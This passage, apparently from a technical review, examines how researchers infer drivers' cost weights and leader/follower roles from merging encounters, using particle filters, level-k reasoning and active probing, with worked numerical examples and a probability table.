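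Hang and colleagues ran both games, but only in simulation. They used traffic recordings to describe aggressive, normal and conservative driving styles, and did not refit the cost weights under each game. Yoo and Langari compared their leader-follower model with records from a study of 100 cars, checking whether inattentive or aggressive drivers had similar proportions of crashes and near crashes in both. They say this is not a true quantitative validation.

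*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, advises choosing between the two games according to whether an interaction is closer to simultaneous negotiation or to one driver committing first. This is reasonable advice for designers of automated cars, who can decide how the car will commit. An analyst working from recordings often cannot tell which case applies, because the timing of the drivers' reactions fits both.

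Refitting would be informative even if no model fit clearly better than the others. In the worked merge, switching between simultaneous moves and "M leads" changed only M's weight. If refitted weights from real merges followed this pattern, conclusions about the followers would be fairly secure, but those about the supposed leaders would depend on the assumed order of moves. Researchers who already fit several variants could check this by publishing each variant's weights alongside its prediction errors.

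## Estimating the roles together with the preferences

Refitting the same recordings under each assumption in turn still treats all the drivers alike, although drivers in recorded traffic sometimes adjust to each other at the same time and sometimes one after the other. Several methods instead estimate, for each encounter, who is leading, who will go first or how far ahead each driver reasons. Most of them can do this only because they assume the drivers' preferences are known.

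### Finding the leader when the costs are known

In *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024) estimate which of two drivers is leading at each moment. They use a particle filter, which keeps many guesses, called particles, and gives more weight to those that match the observations. Each particle includes the cars' positions and speeds and which driver is leading. At every time step, a computer solves a feedback leader-follower game for each particle, looking a second or so ahead. It then raises or lowers the particle's probability depending on how closely the solution matches the cars' observed positions. The estimated probability that driver 1 leads is the total probability of the particles in which driver 1 is the leader. The leader in a particle can also switch, with a probability of 2% per step, so the estimate can shift during an encounter.

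The first test of the filter used a game with a known leader. A shepherd leads and wants to bring a sheep to a barn, while the sheep wants to stay near the shepherd. In 100 simulations, the filter first identified the sheep as the leader, then correctly identified the shepherd from about 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, and was completely uncertain after 4.5 seconds. The early error arose because the filter looked only 1.5 seconds ahead, and the paths it predicted over that time were nearly straight lines that revealed little about who was leading. It became uncertain later because, near the barn, random movements outweighed those the game could explain. Recorded encounters often last only a few seconds, so a filter like this has little time to correct an early error.

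The driving simulations had no true leader, so Khan and Fridovich-Keil checked whether the results matched ordinary expectations about right of way. In one simulation, car 2 follows car 1 for 2.5 seconds and then overtakes it. The filter identified car 1 as the leader at first and switched to car 2 during the manoeuvre. In the other, car 2 starts ahead and merges first while car 1 slows to yield, and the filter identified car 2 as the leader.

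Both results match the expectations, but the overtaking result is weak evidence about influence. Car 1 drove at a constant speed throughout and never reacted to car 2, so car 2's influence on it cannot explain the switch. The filter may only have tracked which car was in front. Khan and Fridovich-Keil warn against judging leadership by appearances. A tailgating driver may seem to be in charge, for example, but the driver in front may be slowing down on purpose, counting on the tailgater not to risk a crash.

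Khan and Fridovich-Keil assume that every driver's cost function is known in advance, so their filter does not infer preferences. They leave estimating costs and leadership together to later work. In their merging simulation, the cost function they gave car 2 favoured merging quickly, but the car's actual path delayed the merge. The filter still identified car 2 as the leader, which suggests that it tolerates some errors in the costs.

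Other errors in the costs can look exactly like a change of leader. Suppose T leads in two versions of the worked merge. In the first, both gap weights are 1, so M gains 4 metres, T drops back 2 metres and 4 metres of the shortfall remain. In the second, M's weight is 0.5 and T's is 1.5, so M gains 2 metres, T drops back 4 metres and 4 metres again remain. A filter that assumes weights of 1 in both merges can fit the second exactly by treating M as the leader. It would then mistake the change in preferences for a change of leader.

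The filter also has no option for simultaneous moves. If both weights are 1 and the drivers choose at the same time, each moves 3.33 metres. That result is equally far from the filter's predictions for M leading and for T leading. The filter would keep giving the two drivers even odds of being the leader, and an analyst could not tell whether nobody was leading or the data were too noisy to show who was.

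### Cautious drivers who look like followers

Liu and colleagues designed a planner for an automated car that has to merge before its lane ends. The planner estimates whether each nearby driver is a leader, who in their model intends to go first, or a follower, who intends to yield. It starts at even odds and assumes that roles do not change during the merge. At each step, it predicts a nearby car's next position under each role, and the role whose prediction is closer to the actual position becomes more probable. It then considers 162 possible paths and picks the best one with an estimated chance of an unsafe outcome below 10%. The designers set the reward weights in advance, so the planner estimates only the roles.

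In one test, the planner took over the merging car in 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101 during the morning rush hour. It merged successfully in 193, ran out of lane in four and collided in one. The other cars repeated their recorded paths whatever the planner did. The test therefore shows that the planner can find a usable gap in real traffic, but not that it can predict how drivers would respond to the automated car. Some of the recorded drivers may have slowed down for the person who originally merged, and the planner would interpret this as yielding to the automated car.

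A simulated test by Liu and colleagues is more informative about inferring preferences. They controlled the main-road cars with a standard car-following model, in which each driver tries to keep a certain time gap to the car ahead. In two of the runs, none of these cars made room for the merging car. With a half-second gap, the planner estimated that they were all probably leaders and waited for them to pass. With a 1.5-second gap, it estimated that the second car was probably a follower and merged in front of it.

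The simulated drivers in these runs differed only in how much distance they liked to keep, so the planner incorrectly attributed a difference in preference to a difference in role. This error is harmless if the aim is to merge, because a large gap is usable whatever the reason for it. But an analyst who accepted the inferred role would attribute the gap to yielding and could then underestimate how much the driver cares about distance.

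### Going first without leading

In the crossing simulation by Peters and colleagues, the robot knew everyone's costs and inferred which equilibrium the people were playing. A two-player version of the problem has two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing. The player who passes first has a slightly lower cost, and the other has to slow down and wait. As in the go-or-yield game, neither player leads, and their preferences are the same in both kinds of equilibrium.

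With three players there are eight kinds of equilibrium. In two of them, all three players circle around each other, and the other six are the possible orders of passing. The method works much like the leadership filter, except that each particle stands for an equilibrium instead of a leader. If none of the solver's 50 random starting points leads to a particular equilibrium, the method cannot infer it, even if people are playing it. Peters and colleagues also assume that the people have already settled on an equilibrium.

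There can therefore be two explanations for the same merge. When car 2 merges first and car 1 yields, Khan and Fridovich-Keil's filter identifies car 2 as the leader. An analyst using equilibrium inference could explain similar paths as a simultaneous game in which both drivers expect car 2 to go first. Neither method includes the other's explanation among its candidates, so a 95% probability from the filter that car 2 leads means only that this explanation is much better than car 1 leading.

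Peters and colleagues suggest that analysts could use the same approach to infer the players' costs as well. Each particle would then have to combine an equilibrium with a set of cost weights, and many of these combinations might predict nearly the same paths.

### Inferring weights and depth of reasoning together

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) estimates drivers' preferences together with their levels of reasoning, which replace the roles of leader and follower. A level-0 driver is short-sighted and does not reason about the other driver's thinking. A level-1 driver expects the other to be at level 0 and makes a noisy best response, a level-2 driver expects the other to be at level 1, and so on. Each level is a rule for reacting to the current situation, so a level-2 driver can count on a level-1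 driver to react, much as a leader counts on a follower.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and computes how drivers at each level would behave under them. For every recording, it starts with all levels equally probable and updates their probabilities as the drivers act. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaging over the levels, and repeats these steps with the new weights until they converge.

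Tian and colleagues developed this method partly to fix problems in earlier studies that assigned leader and follower roles in advance. Those studies ran IRL separately for each driver and gave the algorithm the other driver's actual path, so the learning did not really account for interaction. The inferred rewards could also be wrong if drivers in some recordings did not play their assigned roles. On real driving data, Tian and colleagues found that their method explained and reproduced drivers' behaviour better than one with pre-assigned roles.

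Some of that improvement could come from flexibility alone, because a model that can choose a level for each driver has more ways to fit a recording. In the worked merge, different combinations of level and weight can explain the same behaviour. Suppose that a level-0 driver holds their speed, T's weight is 1 and M gains 2 metres. Ignoring noise, M's gap weight is then 0.25 if M reasons at level 1, 0.67 at level 2 and 0.44 at level 3. The weight does not rise or fall steadily with the level, and one merge is not enough to tell which combination is right.

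The method gets around this by combining recordings. It lets each driver's level vary from one recording to the next, but uses the same weights for everyone in the same position, such as all the merging drivers. This helps if those drivers have similar preferences, but if they don't, the method may attribute a driver's impatience to a different level of reasoning. The analyst also has to decide in advance how a level-0 driver behaves and how noisy the choices are. The method assumes that each driver expects the other's choices to be as noisy as their own.

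### Probing the other driver

Unlike an analyst of recordings, an automated car can choose its own moves and see how the other driver responds. Suppose M is an automated car, T is a person with a gap weight of 1, and M always gains 3.33 metres. T then drops back 3.33 metres whether T responds to M's actual move or chooses at the same time, expecting M's usual move, so no number of such merges would show which T is doing.

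Now suppose M picks at random between gaining 2 metres and gaining 4. If T sees M's move before choosing, T drops back 4 metres in the first case and 3 in the second. If T chooses at the same time as M, T drops back the same distance in both cases. T's response therefore shows whether T is following, and it also gives T's weight, since only a follower with a weight of 1 drops back half a metre less for every extra metre that M gains.

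The moves of human drivers vary too, but often for reasons that also affect the other driver. M may speed up because T has already started to brake, or both may slow down for the same lorry. A random choice by M has no such connection with T, so any difference in T's behaviour must be a response to M's move. That response still does not show whether T is leading. To test that, the automated car would have to change how strongly it reacts to T, and T would have to know beforehand.

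Random moves can be an inefficient way for a leader to learn a follower's preferences. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the leader instead chooses moves that make the follower reveal its preferences quickly. The leader has a short list of hypotheses about the follower's cost function. It predicts the follower's path under each one and chooses the plan that makes the two most similar predictions as different as possible. After each step, it updates the probabilities of the hypotheses and plans again.

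In one simulation, the follower chased one of three rovers and the leader had to work out which one. The leader's best plan was to send the rovers in different directions, which reduced its error by orders of magnitude more than random moves did. In another simulation, a driving assistant suggested a path around a corner to one of three types of driver: one drove slower than suggested, one as suggested and one faster. The chosen suggestions were clearly better than random ones only after six seconds. Ward and colleagues attribute this smaller advantage partly to the edges of the road, which limited what the assistant could suggest.

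*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* covers weights that can take any value, not just those on a short list of hypotheses. The leader chooses the move with the most Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the follower's replies change when the weights change. In 50 simulated runs of 20 rounds each, the estimates varied less with these moves than with random ones.

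Informative moves can raise the leader's cost, so *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* also describes a version in which the leader weighs the information a move would reveal against its cost, with less emphasis on learning in later rounds. In 300 runs of 100 rounds each, this leader usually got close to its best strategy sooner than one that only minimised its expected cost, but the two did about equally well later.

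Both methods assume that the learner leads and that the follower sees the learner's move before responding. The 2025 paper's proof that its estimates approach the true weights also assumes that different weights always produce different behaviour, whatever the leader does. An analyst can therefore use the methods to infer what a follower wants, but not to test whether the other driver is a follower.

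On a road, the most informative move may also be the most dangerous. Suppose M leads and wants to know whether T's gap weight is 1 or 3. If M gains 4 metres, T drops back 3 metres with a weight of 1 and 4.5 with a weight of 3, a difference of 1.5 metres. If M gains nothing, T drops back 5 metres or 7.5, a difference of 2.5. M therefore learns most by leaving the whole gap to T. But if T's weight is only 0.1, T drops back 0.9 metres, and the cars remain 9.1 metres short of a comfortable gap.

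Ward and colleagues do not include collision avoidance in their method, so their simulations leave out the safety limit that an automated car would need in traffic. That limit would rule out some of the most useful moves. The car would also have less to gain from such moves than the simulated leaders did, because it may never meet the same driver again. The other driver may object to being tested, or may try to discourage cars from pushing in by refusing to yield. Ward and colleagues also leave out followers who act deceptively.

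### Averaging over the roles

An analyst who has only a recording could average over several interaction assumptions instead of choosing one. The version of the opening merge with distances of 2, 4 and 4 metres fits simultaneous moves, M leading and T leading equally well, with different weights under each assumption.

The table shows the probability of each explanation under three views about drivers' preferences. In all three, the analyst starts with even odds on the order of play and measures the distances accurately. "Usually near" means that drivers' weights follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical value. In the last column, T's weight is still usually near 1.

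| Explanation | M's weight | T's weight | No view about the weights | Both weights usually near 1 | M's weight usually near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 23% | 48% |
| M leads | 1 | 1 | 33% | 60% | 18% |
| T leads | 0.5 | 1.5 | 33% | 17% | 34% |
| Average weight for M | | | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

If we have no prior view about the weights, the recording doesn't change the odds of the three explanations. The average weight for M is then 0.67, which none of them supports. Reporting only this average would hide the uncertainty about whether M's weight is 0.5 or 1.

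An analyst who already has a view about the weights will seem to learn who led. One who assumes that most drivers have weights near 1 will infer that M probably led, because that would make both drivers typical. But if the analyst assumes that merging drivers tend to care less about gaps, perhaps because their lane is ending, the same recording will suggest that M probably didn't lead. The analyst's assumption about preferences therefore determines the inferred role, which in turn determines the inferred preferences.

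More recordings can resolve this circularity, but how well they do so depends on how much freedom the model has. In the earlier test, M leads merges with partners whose weights are 1 and 3. Even if the analyst allows a different order of play in each merge, M's inferred weight is the same in both only if M led both times and has a weight of 1.

Real drivers might also lead partially, expecting the other driver to respond but underestimating how much. With the first partner, a partial leader expects each extra metre of effort to remove between half a metre of the shortfall, as a full leader would expect, and a whole metre, as a simultaneous mover would. If the analyst lets this expectation vary freely from merge to merge, any weight from 0.5 to 1 can explain both recordings. For example, with a weight of 0.5, M chose simultaneously with the first partner and was a partial leader with the second,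 expecting each extra metre to remove half a metre of the shortfall when it actually removed a quarter.

The freer model no longer forces partial leaders into the wrong role, but it gives a range of possible weights, the largest twice the smallest, instead of an exact answer. Restricting how leadership varies can narrow that range. For example, if M anticipates the same share of each partner's response, the two recordings fit only if that share is 100% and M's weight is 1.
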